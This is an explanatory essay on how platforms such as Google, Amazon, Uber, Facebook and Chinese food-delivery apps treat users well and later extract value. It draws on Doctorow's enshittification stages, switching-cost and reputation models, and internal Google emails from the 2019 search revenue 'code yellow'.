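# Platforms and pricing algorithms that served users well and later turned extractive

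## What counts as a reversal

Google sells advertisements that appear among its search results. When it began adding extra links beneath an advertiser's main link, such as one to a shop's sale page, it didn't charge advertisers more for them. From 2017, it charged for these links through the automated auction that sets what each advertiser pays.

A reversal is a documented case in which a platform's incentives changed and the platform then gave worse terms to a group it had served on good terms. The group may be searchers, advertisers, shopkeepers, drivers or passengers. Reversals also bear on a general question about cooperation, which is how to tell whether a stronger party that treats a weaker one well will continue to do so.

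### The basic terms

A two-sided platform is a business that brings two groups together and sets terms for each. Uber, for example, matches riders with drivers and sets both the fare and the driver's pay. Many such businesses grow through a network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In *Social Quitting*, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2023) gave the example of Facebook, where people joined to be with those already there, and others then joined to be with them.

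A switching cost is what a user loses by moving to a rival, in money, effort, data or contacts. When Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, everyone's friends were on MySpace. So Facebook offered a tool that logged in to a person's MySpace account, copied the waiting messages into Facebook and posted the replies back, which let people move without losing touch with their friends. Once Facebook was dominant, Doctorow adds, it sued newcomers whose tools let people keep in touch with their friends without using Facebook.

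Lock-in means that switching costs or network effects keep users who would otherwise leave. Doctorow's companion post, also called *Social Quitting*, describes a parent who dislikes Facebook but stays because the child's baseball team organises everything there. Lock-in gives a company room to make its service worse. Suppose a service is worth $10 a month to a user after she subtracts its annoyances, a rival is worth $8, and moving would cost her the equivalent of $5 a month. The company can make its service almost $7 a month worse before she gains by leaving. If moving were free, that margin would be $2.

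Three more terms describe where a platform's conditions usually get worse. The take rate is the share of a customer's payment that the platform keeps. If Amazon keeps $9 of the $20 that a shopper pays a seller for a cat bed, the take rate is 45 percent. Ad load is the amount of advertising per page, session or query, so a results page with five paid entries out of ten has an ad load of one half. In *Tiktok's enshittification*, published on his blog Pluralistic in January 2023, Doctorow put Amazon's fees to sellers at more than 45 percent of the sale price, and the share of advertisements in the first five screens of results for "cat bed" at half. Dynamic pricing means that an algorithm sets the price, and sometimes the pay, for each transaction instead of using a published rate, as when two passengers get different quotes for the same journey an hour apart.

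### Good treatment that lasts only while it pays

Instrumental cooperation means treating another party well only because, and only as long as, it serves one's own goal. Suppose two shopping sites both put the best match at the top of every search. One site's managers do so only because shoppers would otherwise go to a rival, while the other's would continue even if every rival closed. Shoppers cannot tell the two sites apart while the rivals stay open, because the sites would behave differently only if the rivals closed.

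Those circumstances rarely arise while a company is growing. Doctorow imagines a new social network that truthfully advertises the terms of an old one: posts you didn't ask for, ads you can't skip, and a lot of spying. Nobody would join. So a company that intends to squeeze its users later must start with good terms, and a company with no such intention will do so anyway. If both kinds are nearly certain to treat early users well, good early treatment should barely change anyone's opinion about which kind a company is. A user who first thought the odds were even should still think so after ten years of excellent service.

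A growing company can give evidence that it doesn't plan to exploit its users later by doing things that would be foolish if it did. The obvious example is making it easy to leave. Doctorow points to Mastodon, a social network of many independently run servers, where users can move from one server to another and keep their followers. Generous prices and a clean page are much weaker evidence, because a company that planned to exploit its users later would offer them too.

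Some instrumental generosity is a lure. Doctorow compares it to a rigged fairground game in which the operator lets one player win a giant teddy bear, so that the winner will carry it around all day and attract other players. He thought TikTok was doing this in early 2023, after Forbes reported that its staff used a "heating" tool to push chosen videos into millions of feeds, often to court influencers and brands. But instrumental cooperation needn't involve tricks or insincerity. A baker who makes good bread to keep her customers is cooperating instrumentally, and few customers mind. A company's conduct is also instrumental if its owners fund good service only as long as it brings in growth, even if its engineers sincerely care about users.

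### Doctorow's three stages

The best-known account of reversals is Doctorow's account of enshittification, also called platform decay. It describes how a platform gives surplus to different groups in turn. Surplus is economists' term for the value a person gets from a service minus the burdens of using it, which include advertisements and surveillance as well as the price. The platform controls most of the settings that determine who gets the surplus.

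At first, the platform gives surplus to its users. It carries few advertisements, collects little data openly and shows people what they asked to see, often at a loss that investors cover. Once enough users have joined and cannot easily leave, the platform shifts surplus from them to business customers through cheap advertising, low commissions or a lot of free traffic. When those businesses also depend on the platform, it takes the surplus back and passes it to its shareholders.

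A platform can repeat the last two steps many times. Doctorow describes how Facebook could fill users' feeds with posts from sports sites until every sports site believed it had to be there. It could then cut their traffic and use users' attention to lure health sites or casual games instead. Businesses in the same industry keep one another on the platform much as friends do, because none dares to be the only one missing.

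*Tiktok's enshittification* argues that a reversal is possible because a platform stands between buyers and sellers, where it can hold each hostage to the other, and because it can easily change how it allocates value. A platform can favour a supplier by changing a number in a ranking formula, whereas a department store has to move its shelves. Doctorow calls the constant adjustment of such numbers "twiddling".

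Doctorow's wording has since shifted on two points. His 2023 list of stages ended with the platform's death, and *Social Quitting* opened by describing a "mass exodus" from Twitter and Facebook as under way, but Facebook still exists. The 2025 book, as quoted by de Tena in the Spanish review *Cory Doctorow*, lists four steps, and in the fourth the platform has turned into a giant heap of rubbish (Doctorow uses a cruder word). His companion post had already described platforms surviving in a "very brittle equilibrium", in which they leave users and businesses only the bare minimum that keeps them there. He still describes it that way, according to Larkin (2026) in *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*, with users who hate the service but struggle to leave and a company under threat that they will all go at once. Survival in a worse state also fits the record better than death does, so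 a reversal need not end in collapse.

Doctorow has also changed how he explains the cause. In January 2023 he called the process "seemingly inevitable". A year later, in *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*, Doctorow (2024) described its stages as symptoms, which implies a separate cause. In *Enshittification, successi e arrabbiature*, an afterword to the Italian edition of his book, Doctorow (2026) says more bluntly that technology executives ruined the internet because they could, after politicians and regulators had dismantled the rules that punished firms for exploiting workers, customers and suppliers. If decay comes with the business model, every successful platform should eventually show it, but if it comes from a lack of restraint, platforms that face strong rivals or strict rules should show less of it. Economists object to both explanations, and Belleflamme, in *"Enshittification",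 Explained*, accepts a strong tendency but denies that it is a law of nature.

### A word that outgrew its definition

The Oxford English Dictionary has found scattered uses of "enshittification" from 2013 on, but Doctorow gave the word its present meaning. Language Log's *Macquarie's 2024 WOTY is "enshittification"* traces that meaning to his post of 15 November 2022, an early printing of *Social Quitting*, and to another about Amazon thirteen days later. His January 2023 post about TikTok made the word popular. The American Dialect Society (2024) chose it as Word of the Year for 2023, and Australia's Macquarie Dictionary did so for 2024. Doctorow's book *Enshittification: Why Everything Suddenly Got Worse and What to Do About It* came out in October 2025. A later note in Making Science Public's *Enshittification* (2025) records that the Oxford dictionary added the word in June 2026. By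 then, the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Breaking Free* (2026) had adopted both the term and Doctorow's stages.

The meaning of "enshittification" loosened as the word spread. The American Dialect Society defines it as "worsening of a digital platform through reduction in quality of service", which omits the sequence Doctorow described. Macquarie's definition adds profit-seeking as the cause and covers products and services that are not platforms. One commenter on the Language Log post complained that nearly everybody now used the word wrongly, since it properly described a specific series of betrayals by a firm that had put itself between businesses and their customers. Doctorow's book explicitly gives readers permission to use the word loosely. But the loose sense is of little use as evidence about cooperation, because a service can get worse when its owner runs out of money or loses its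 best engineers, and neither would show why it was good before.

### Higher prices and lower quality

Doctorow groups Amazon's below-cost prices with its clean, useful search page as benefits from the same period. They need to be treated separately because they end in different ways.

In a subsidy-then-raise case, a company sells below cost to win customers, then charges more for much the same thing. Part of any such increase only ends the subsidy, since a taxi ride that cost $15 to provide could not sell for $10 forever. The part that needs explaining is any amount above the company's costs, or above what a competitive market would bear. A claim of extraction therefore has to compare the new price with one of those benchmarks as well as with the old price.

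When a platform decays, its quality falls, often while its price stays at zero. According to Belleflamme, this happens because market power tends to appear as more clutter, biased rankings and heavier use of personal data where one side of a platform pays nothing. These changes are harder for users to notice and for researchers to measure than a change in price, because a fare appears on a receipt but users aren't shown the better result that would have come first.

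A product can become both overpriced and worse. In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had charged more than a competitive price for the text advertisements on its search pages. The court also found that the product had degraded, because advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered their advertisements and could no longer opt out of keyword matching, according to passages of the opinion set out in the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. These findings are not final, as both sides have appealed. Google asked the appeals court in October 2026 to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

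### The four-part test

A case counts as a reversal, whether of price or of quality, if there is evidence of four things:

1. The group had good terms at a known time. A price list, a published policy, an internal document or a court's finding will do; fond memories of how search used to be will not.
2. The same group later had worse terms, on evidence of the same standard.
3. Between those two times the company's incentives changed, and the change has a date.
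4. An algorithm or automated rule carried out the worsening.

The group that was served well must be the same group that is later harmed, because platforms move value between groups. If Facebook shows more advertisements and charges less for each, users have lost and advertisers have gained, and averaging the two groups would hide both changes.

The change in incentives is the hardest part to establish. It is also the easiest to argue in a circle, by treating a fee increase as proof that the company no longer needed its sellers' goodwill. The change needs separate evidence, such as a rival leaving the market, a revenue target that managers were about to miss, or a stock listing. Slowing growth can also qualify. Larkin reports Doctorow's argument that investors value a mature company at 10 to 20 times its yearly earnings and a growing technology company at about twice that, so a firm whose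 growth falters has a lot to lose if investors see it as mature. For Google's extra links, the free period and the charge from 2017 establish the before and after, and the auction is the automated rule, but showing what changed in Google's incentives requires separate evidence.

To count as a reversal here, a change must involve an algorithm. An automated rule can change terms for millions of people at once, or differently for each of them, and those affected may not find out. Twitter's dismissal of its content moderators made the service worse for many people, but it does not count because managers did it themselves, in public.

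TikTok in January 2023 would not have counted as a reversal. Forbes had documented that the company used its heating tool to give selected accounts generous treatment, but the withdrawal of that treatment was still only a prediction by Doctorow.

A case that counts as a reversal fits the pattern that instrumental cooperation would produce, but it may have another explanation. New owners may have dropped a commitment that the old ones would have kept, or costs may have risen in the same year that a competitor closed. Google Search, Google's ad auction, Amazon, Uber and Facebook all reversed, but this doesn't show how common reversals are among platforms in general. These five are well documented largely because their terms got worse and somebody sued, leaked or complained. To estimate the rate, we would have to start from a list of platforms drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn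 out.

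## Why a firm may treat users well and then stop

Economists began modelling this pattern in earnest in the 1980s, in work on switching costs. In their models, the firm cares only about profit throughout, and its customers may be fully aware of this. It gives new customers a bargain and old ones a worse deal.

### The bargain and the rip-off

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the field, sets out the simplest version, which has two identical firms and one customer who will buy once now and once later. Suppose each sale costs the firm 10, and switching to the other firm would cost the customer 4. Neither firm can commit now to a later price.

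In the later sale, the firm that missed the first one can offer the customer a price no lower than its cost of 10, and switching would cost her another 4. The firm that already has her can therefore charge just under 14 and keep her, for a profit of about 4. Both firms expect this, so when they compete for the first sale, each will give up as much as 4 to win her, and the price falls to 6. She pays 6 and then about 14, for a total of about 20, the same as two sales at cost.

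Her second purchase costs more than twice as much as her first, but she loses nothing overall. In this version, that is true whether or not she expected the increase, because the firms expected it and competed for her by giving up their later profit in lower prices at the start.

In the example, the early price of 6 was only a means to profit, since either firm would have charged 14 on the first day if it could have, but the customer was not harmed. Evidence that a platform treated users well only for profit is therefore not by itself evidence that they ended up worse off.

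### When users do lose

Farrell and Klemperer warn that the simplest models are misleading, because early competition often doesn't return all of the later profit to customers. If competition lowers the first price only to 9 and the later price is 14, the customer pays 23 in total.

Klemperer (2005) argues in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that switching costs can themselves weaken early competition. A firm that fails to win a customer today can usually still earn something later by attracting its rivals' less attached customers, so it has less reason to compete for her now. Customers also respond less to a price cut if they expect higher prices later. In most theoretical models, switching costs therefore raise profits. Klemperer thought there was little convincing evidence of this from real markets, though a few laboratory experiments were consistent with the models.

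Users also lose when the first price would have to be negative. Suppose an online service costs 1 per period to provide and has the same switching cost of 4. The firm can later charge 5, so full competition would push the first price to minus 3, which means paying people to join. Farrell and Klemperer point out that such offers attract people who take the money and never come back. If the firm sets the first price at zero instead, a user pays 5 over two periods for a service that costs 2 to provide. The firm may keep the extra 3 as profit. It may also spend the 3 on advertising to attract her, in which case she is still worse off and the firm gains no profit.

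This fits search engines and social networks better than the first example does, because they were free from the start. They can give users some of the later profit in advance through higher quality, such as a cleaner page or better features, and, as Farrell and Klemperer note, they can recover it by lowering quality.

Short-sighted customers lose out when the firms' costs differ. Suppose switching firms costs a customer 4. The first sale costs either firm 10, but the later one will cost firm A 10 and firm B only 8. If B wins the customer, it can later charge her 14, since A can't charge less than 10 without losing money and she would pay another 4 to switch. If A wins her, it can later charge only 12. That would earn it 2, so it can afford to lose 2 on the first sale and charge 8, which brings her total to 20. A customer who looks ahead will therefore choose B only if its first price is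 6 or less, and she pays 20 either way. A customer who looks only at the first price takes B's offer of just under 8 and ends up paying almost 22.

In markets with network effects, firms compete hardest for early users, whose choices decide which network wins. People who join later, when no serious rival is left, pay the higher price without ever having had the lower one. So when a platform starts treating "sellers" or "drivers" worse as a group, many of them may never have had the better terms.

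Many platforms also have to give old and new users the same terms because everyone sees the same page. The price is then a compromise between exploiting old users and attracting new ones. Klemperer's survey describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which firms with many existing customers set higher prices. As a platform accumulates users, its terms should gradually get worse for them, even if nobody decides to exploit them. Dynamic pricing makes the compromise less necessary, since an algorithm can offer a low price to a new user and a high price to a regular one at the same time.

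### When exploitation pays

A platform deals with its users thousands of times, not twice. It could exploit them on any of those occasions, for instance by selling the top search result to the highest bidder, and they could respond by leaving. Economists treat this as a repeated game, in which the same parties keep meeting and can react to what happened before. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, gives a simple version with one seller and one buyer. Its condition for honesty, put in general terms, is that a firm keeps serving its users well if

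one-time gain from exploiting them ≤ d/(1−d) × profit it then loses each period.

Here d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm puts on the next period's profit compared with this period's. Losing 1 in every future period is equivalent to losing d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1−d) now. If d is 0.8, that is 4.

Suppose a firm could gain 6 at once by exploiting its users, but their anger would then cost it 6 a period. Given how much the firm values future profit, those losses add up to 24, so it treats users well. Over time, users build up contacts, reviews and purchase histories that they can't take elsewhere, until most of them would stay however angry they were. The loss then falls to 1 a period, or 4 in all, which is less than the gain of 6, so the firm exploits them. Lock-in alone causes the switch, since the firm is as patient as before and the immediate gain is the same.

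The turning point in this example is a loss of 1.5 a period. As growing lock-in reduces the loss from 6 to 5, then 3, then 2, the firm's conduct doesn't change, so its record stays spotless until the turn and gives users no warning. Anyone who wanted a warning would have to watch how many users could still leave.

Impatience can have the same effect as lock-in. With a loss of 2 a period and a discount factor d of 0.8, exploitation costs the firm 8, and it cooperates. If d drops to 0.7, the cost falls to about 4.7 and the firm exploits. A manager who has to meet this quarter's revenue target may act as if d had dropped, even when the company's long-run prospects haven't changed. Cabral makes a related point about loans, where a borrower whose project pays badly this year has more reason to run off with the money, even if his average return is unchanged. So trust lasts only if cooperating is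 worthwhile even in the worst period.

Cooperation also depends on whether users can recognise exploitation. Cabral considers a seller whose good products sometimes break anyway. If honest work costs the seller 60 percent of what the product is worth, and good products never break, any d above 0.6 can keep him honest. If a fifth of the good products break regardless, d has to be above 0.75, because buyers who punish every breakage will sometimes punish an honest seller, which reduces his profit from being honest. Similarly, people who get a poor search result can't tell whether the web had nothing better or somebody paid for the top place.

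### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked how customers could keep a firm honest if no court would enforce its promises. Their answer was to pay it more than its costs. A firm that only covers its costs has no future profit to lose, so it will cheat whenever cheating is profitable. The premium, which they compare to "protection money", gives the firm future profits to protect. Competing firms then spend these expected profits on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a brand name or an expensive sign. This spending works like a bond that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

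In their model, every customer hears about the cheating and stops buying, but locked-in users keep buying. A dominant platform may have an enormous bond, decades of expected profit, but its locked-in users can't make it forfeit any of that profit. A platform's size and success are therefore poor grounds for trusting it unless its users can leave.

Klein and Leffler also observe that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more future sales to lose. When growth slows, the firm has less to lose by cheating its customers. This is a reason to expect a platform to treat users worse as it matures, separate from Doctorow's argument about how investors value growing companies.

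If everyone knows the day a firm will close, the prospect of future sales can't keep it honest at any point. It will cheat on the last day because it has no later sales to lose. Customers therefore won't trust it that day, so it has no future sales to lose by cheating the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Trust can survive if customers know that the firm will close but not when.

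Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, which lets them study self-interest alone. Such models show that a purely self-interested firm could serve users well and then badly, but they can't prove that self-interest is why a real company did so. There could be other explanations, such as a change of owners.

### Trust that is worth more later

In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), one party must decide whether to rely on another that may be a friend or an enemy, and can judge it only by its conduct. An enemy then has good reason to act like a friend for a while, because each useful service makes people more willing to trust it with something bigger. The theory also describes when it is worthwhile to exploit such a reputation.

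Suppose an enemy will have three chances to help or betray someone, with stakes of 1, 2 and 10. It loses the stake if it helps and gains the stake if it betrays, and after a betrayal nobody trusts it again. Betraying at once gains it 1. Helping twice and then betraying gains it 10 minus 3, or 7, so it helps until the third chance. If the stakes rise only from 1 to 1.5 to 2, it gains most by betraying at the start, when it can do the least harm.

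Stakes on a platform often rise steeply. A higher fee matters little to a shopkeeper who makes 5 percent of her sales through a marketplace, but a great deal to one who makes 90 percent of them there. A marketplace that exploits her may not have been her enemy all along, as Sobel's villain was. In the repeated-game example, the firm had no plan to exploit anybody but started doing so when the loss fell below 1.5. The shopkeeper can't distinguish the two cases from the years of good treatment.

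Cabral uses "trust" for the expectation that someone will do something, and "reputation" for the belief that someone is a certain kind of person or firm. A seller can be right to trust a marketplace with this year's sales but wrong to think it is a good company. Trust and reputation also affect each other. In one of Cabral's models, a self-interested seller that can pass for a good one works harder when its reputation is better, because it has more to lose, but stops making any effort in the last period.

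### A sudden jump, then stagnation

In *The General Theory of Enshittification*, Paul Krugman presents a small model of a business with network effects. The firm keeps its price low while its customer base grows, then raises the price in a single jump, after which the base stops growing. The low price is an investment in the size of the network, and the firm stops making that investment once the network is as large as it wants.

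Krugman left quality out of the model, so the firm can exploit customers only by raising its price. He thinks real firms may exploit customers more gradually so that customers don't notice, but he was struck by how suddenly Uber became profitable. In the model, a monopolist does best by exploiting its customers enough to stop growth but not enough to drive them out. Facebook fits this pattern, since its user base has levelled off but not collapsed. Krugman suspects that the last of Doctorow's original stages, the death of the platform, was wishful thinking.

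He also concludes that the people who run such companies "were never nice guys". His model can't support that, since it assumes from the start that the firm seeks profit. He quotes better evidence from Doctorow, who points out that Mark Zuckerberg ran Facebook both when people liked it and after they stopped. This rules out a change of boss as the explanation, but not a change of mind or pressure from investors. However, Doctorow adds that Zuckerberg took outside capital very early, long before the service got worse.

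### Why decay isn't automatic

Krugman calls this shift from generosity to exploitation the natural life cycle of any industry with strong network effects. Belleflamme (2025), in *Are digital platforms bound to decay?*, is more doubtful. He agrees that platforms start out generous. A new ride-hailing app needs drivers to attract riders and riders to attract drivers, so it offers one group good terms to bring in the other. But he disputes that a platform can later take all the value for itself, because users create much of that value for one another, and the value shrinks when users leave.

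As a rough calculation, suppose a platform's total value grows with the square of its number of users, and the platform keeps 20 percent of a total of 100. If it doubles its share to 40 percent and a third of its users leave, the total falls to about 44 and the platform keeps about 18, less than before. If lock-in limits the departures to a tenth of users, the total falls only to 81 and the platform keeps about 32. Belleflamme's objection is sound, but users are protected only to the extent that they can leave.

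His test for real harm is close to the calculation in the switching-cost model. Generous early deals followed by tougher terms can be acceptable, but weak early deals followed by heavy extraction are dangerous. He also points out that many dominant platforms survive, usually in a degraded but profitable state. He adds that some big ones have maintained or improved what they offer, which would mean that dominance alone isn't enough to cause decay.

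In Belleflamme's view, fierce competition can also lead platforms to treat users worse. Platforms that are losing money to win users may lower their service and labour standards, and when riders or sellers get a worse deal, customers soon do too. Klein and Leffler's argument implies the same, since firms that have competed away all their future profit have none to lose by treating customers badly.

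### China's food-delivery war

Belleflamme's example is food delivery in China, where Meituan, JD.com and Alibaba's Ele.me spent billions on discounts. Customers got very cheap meals, while the platforms squeezed restaurants, drove down riders' pay and reduced their own profits. The industry's price war eventually cost more than 200 billion yuan, according to 每经网's *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (2026), a Chinese business report friendly to Meituan.

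Merchants paid for some of this generosity. China's market regulator found that many platforms had pressed merchants to join their subsidy programmes (Yin, 2026, *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*). There are also signs that quality fell. In the first half of 2026, the regulator imposed penalties of 3.597 billion yuan on seven platforms, including Meituan, JD.com and Ele.me, for tolerating "ghost takeaways", sellers that lack the genuine restaurant they advertise (张, 2026, *整治“内卷式”竞争！市场监管总局上半年开展反垄断合规整改，有平台抽成费率下降可为司机减负超13亿元*). The regulator announced the penalties as part of a campaign against ruinous competition, which is consistent with Belleflamme's account, but a platform can also make money from fake restaurants when competition is less intense.

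By the autumn of 2026 the war was dying down. The business writer 智远同学 (2026), in *美团想起来自己是开公司的了* (roughly, "Meituan remembers that it is a company"), went through Meituan's results for the third quarter:

| Meituan, July to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing, billion yuan | 33.8 | 27.0 |
| Marketing per 100 yuan of revenue | over 35 | over 23 |
| Operating result, billion yuan | −19.8 | 2.7 |

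Analysts estimated that Meituan was still delivering fewer meals than a year before, but at higher prices. A lunch that used to cost 8 or 9 yuan may now cost well over 10. JD.com and Alibaba were also reducing their losses at the time.

Customers' terms were good and then got worse, but so far this looks more like the end of a subsidy than extraction. Meituan's net profit for the quarter was 2.07 billion yuan, less than 2 percent of its revenue. Its operating profit included about 3.4 billion yuan from investment gains and other income, without which it would have made a small operating loss. Its costs had also risen because work injury insurance began to cover delivery riders nationwide in July.

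Lock-in doesn't explain the timing either, because many customers left when the discounts ended. 每经网 reports that the subsidies of Meituan's rivals had mostly brought in cheap orders for tea and other drinks, from people who seldom came back. Farrell and Klemperer warned about such worthless customers. The platforms became less generous after they had lost huge sums and while the state was pressing them to stop the subsidies.

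That pressure has continued. In June 2026 the regulator published draft rules that would ban delivery platforms from selling below cost or forcing merchants into subsidy schemes, and would require them to disclose their subsidy data (Xu, 2026, *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars*; Yin). In September it began investigating units of Meituan and Alibaba (AsiaOne, 2026, *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations*).

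A ban on selling below cost would protect restaurants and smaller rivals, but it could hurt customers where switching costs are high. In the example at the start of this section, the ban would raise the first price from 6 to 10 and leave the later price at 14, so the customer would pay 24 instead of 20. Food-delivery customers can keep several apps on one phone, which should make the effect much smaller for them.

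## Google Search: results, defaults and the 2019 revenue emergency

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, doctoral students at Stanford, published *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, a paper about their prototype, Google. In an appendix on advertising, they predicted that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

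Brin and Page used a search for "cellular phone" to show how advertising could bias results. Google's first result was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they doubted that a search engine paid to show phone ads could justify that result to its advertisers. In a subtler case, one major search engine didn't show a large airline's home page to people who searched for the airline by name, and the airline had bought an expensive ad for that same search. Better results would have made the ad unnecessary, so a search engine that sells ads has a reason to keep its results poor. Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and academic. They founded Google as a company in September 1998, and it was selling ads by 2000.

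### Keeping ads and ranking apart

One of Google's two early safeguards against the bias its founders had predicted was that nobody could buy a place in the unpaid results. Before Google went public in 2004, Brin and Page told investors that its results were unbiased, that it took no payment for them and that it labelled its ads clearly. Archived pages from the early years fit this description. A results page for "hotel" from 2000 had two ads at the top, in coloured boxes marked "sponsored link" (Sanderson, 2024, *A US judge just called Google the 'highest quality search engine'*).

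Google kept the people who ranked results away from the people who sold ads. In 2015, Google's John Mueller denied a rumour that the company made it hard for websites to rank well so that they would buy ads, and said the separation was "very, very strong", according to Search Engine Journal. Engineers who never see revenue figures can't trade quality for revenue, even under pressure.

But these safeguards protected only the order of the unpaid results. They set no limit on how many ads could appear above those results, and senior executives, who oversaw both search and ads, could change the rules.

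### Paying to be the default

Many people use whichever search engine comes with their phone or browser. Google was studying the value of defaults by March 2007, the date of a Google presentation called "On Strategic Value of Default Home Page to Google". The presentation is on the list of trial exhibits that the U.S. Department of Justice posted in 2023.

Google later paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers a share of its ad revenue to make it the default search engine. It spent $26.3 billion on these payments in 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal court rules against Google in landmark search monopoly case* (2024). Judge Amit Mehta, who tried the US government's antitrust case against Google, found in his August 2024 opinion that the payments were almost four times all of Google's other search-specific costs combined.

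Judge Mehta ruled that Google's default-search contracts were illegal because they kept rivals out. In his later opinion on remedies, *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) wrote that the contracts covered about half of US searches. Search engines learn from what people click on, so rivals that get few searches find it hard to improve. However, he didn't think the contracts were the only reason for Google's dominance, and he repeated his earlier finding that Google had built the industry's best search engine. Google says that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it was best for their users and earned them the most ad revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

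*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Allcott, Castillo, Gentzkow and colleagues, gives each side some support. It reports an experiment with 2,354 desktop users in the United States. When the researchers required Google users to choose a search engine, the share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But of the users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it afterwards. When the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. So most people prefer Google when asked, but some of them have never given a rival a fair trial, and others don't bother to change their default.

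The payments also affect who benefits from competition. In the simplest switching-cost model, firms compete for customers by charging a low first price, which gives customers some of the later profit in advance. Google competed by giving a share of its profit to Apple and other distributors. Searchers may have received some of this indirectly, for example through a free browser, but the payments gave Google no reason to show them fewer ads.

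### The code yellow

By 2018 the pressure for revenue was affecting users. In October, Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran Google's advertising business, told a finance executive that many engineers and product managers wanted to leave because they thought the company paid "lip service to the user experience". In *a few thoughts about tomorrow's meeting*, Raghavan (2018) wrote that more than one departing employee had felt pressed to make changes affecting users "that they wouldn't have contemplated a couple of years ago". This is strong evidence that Google's incentives had changed, and roughly when, because Raghavan ran the division that earned the money. However, he was referring mainly to search ads, not to how Google ranked its results.

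A week later Meredith Hoffer, a marketing director for Google Search, discussed how to answer critics who said the company's incentives conflicted with its users' interests. Hoffer (2018) thought the best answer was to show that the two were aligned, and asked whether Google should offer a paid version without ads.

On 5 February 2019 the advertising executive Jerry Dischler announced a "code yellow" for search revenue, on behalf of himself and a colleague who signed as Shiv. A code yellow is Google's term for a problem urgent enough to take people off other work. The email, which a Chrome manager forwarded to the head of search under the title *search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), gave three causes:

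- People were making fewer searches than Google had forecast, especially on desktop computers, and its Chrome browser might be partly responsible.
- The advertising teams were releasing changes that raised revenue slightly later than they had the year before.
- Some advertisers and industries were spending less, including US financial services and car companies.

The emergency would end once revenue had matched the forecast for at least a week and the teams were on track with their planned launches. Dischler added that Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue, so recipients should keep the message to themselves.

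Google reassigned engineers from search and Chrome to find out why searches had slowed. In his email, Dischler did not ask anyone to make results worse. The Star's report from the trial, *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*, says the emergency lasted seven weeks but also that it ended in mid-March, less than six weeks after it began.

Ben Gomes, the head of search, objected the next morning in *Getting ridiculous*, writing, "We are getting too close to the money" (Gomes, 2019). He was willing to help investigate the missing searches but not the missing revenue, and he worried that growth had become all anybody thought about. The email thread had begun five days earlier, after finance staff asked for about three million more daily desktop users in the United States and Germany. Shashi Thakur, a colleague, refused to promise any such number and wrote, "There was a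 good reason our founders separated search from ads."

### Why more searches can mean worse results

Google was considering a goal of raising commercial searches, such as those for products, by 2 percent in 2019. Thakur compared search to a shopping mall. His team wanted people to visit often but finish quickly in each shop, so a better search engine might lead to fewer searches per visit.

The total number of searches is the number of tasks people bring to Google multiplied by the searches each task takes. Suppose people bring 100 tasks and need 1.5 searches for each, or 150 in all. A change that makes results worse might raise that to 1.8 searches per task. If people bring 5 percent fewer tasks in the first few months, the total still rises to 171, and a manager who looks only at those months would conclude that the change had worked. If people eventually bring 20 percent fewer tasks than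 at the start, the total falls to 144.

Gomes made a similar argument in an unsent draft reply to Raghavan. He wrote that he could easily increase searches in the short term by turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. "The easy ways are almost all bad," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Digital Journal. He thought that counting searches would subtly harm decisions about new features even if his team refused to do such things on purpose. At the trial he testified that Google would never have turned off spelling correction.

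He largely won this argument. Raghavan had praised the "heroic" engineering that ended the emergency but warned that the year's plan would still need "drastic steps on the query side". The Star reports that the two men then met and agreed to replace the count of searches with a measure based on groups of searches.

### After the emergency

Within weeks, the advertising side was pressing for more searches again. It wanted to undo a change Chrome had made to its address bar seven months earlier, which had led people to search less. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, replied that everyone agreed undoing it would be worse for users, and he offered other ways to get more searches.

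In *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), an email of 3 May, Dischler asked his colleagues to reconsider. The sales team was about to miss its quota for a second quarter in a row, and he expected investors to push the share price down. "How badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" he asked, and the thread ends without an answer. He also said he had not pushed harder because he didn't want to poison any team's culture.

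Cabral's condition for honesty, in which a firm weighs a gain now against later losses, describes this choice well. Sabharwal feared that small annoyances would drive people away from Chrome and that Google would eventually lose far more searches as a result. Dischler had a target to meet by the end of June. A bad quarter that spring made Google give less weight to later losses, while its power over users had not suddenly grown.

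Dischler's email also mentions a new mobile layout, "very revenue positive", that the search team was hurrying to release by the end of May. On 22 May Google announced a redesigned mobile page that put a website's icon and name at the top of each unpaid result and a bold "Ad" label in the same place on each ad. This may have been the layout Dischler meant, since the timing fits, but he didn't describe it. If so, the search team had helped to meet a revenue target with a change that made ads and unpaid results look more alike.

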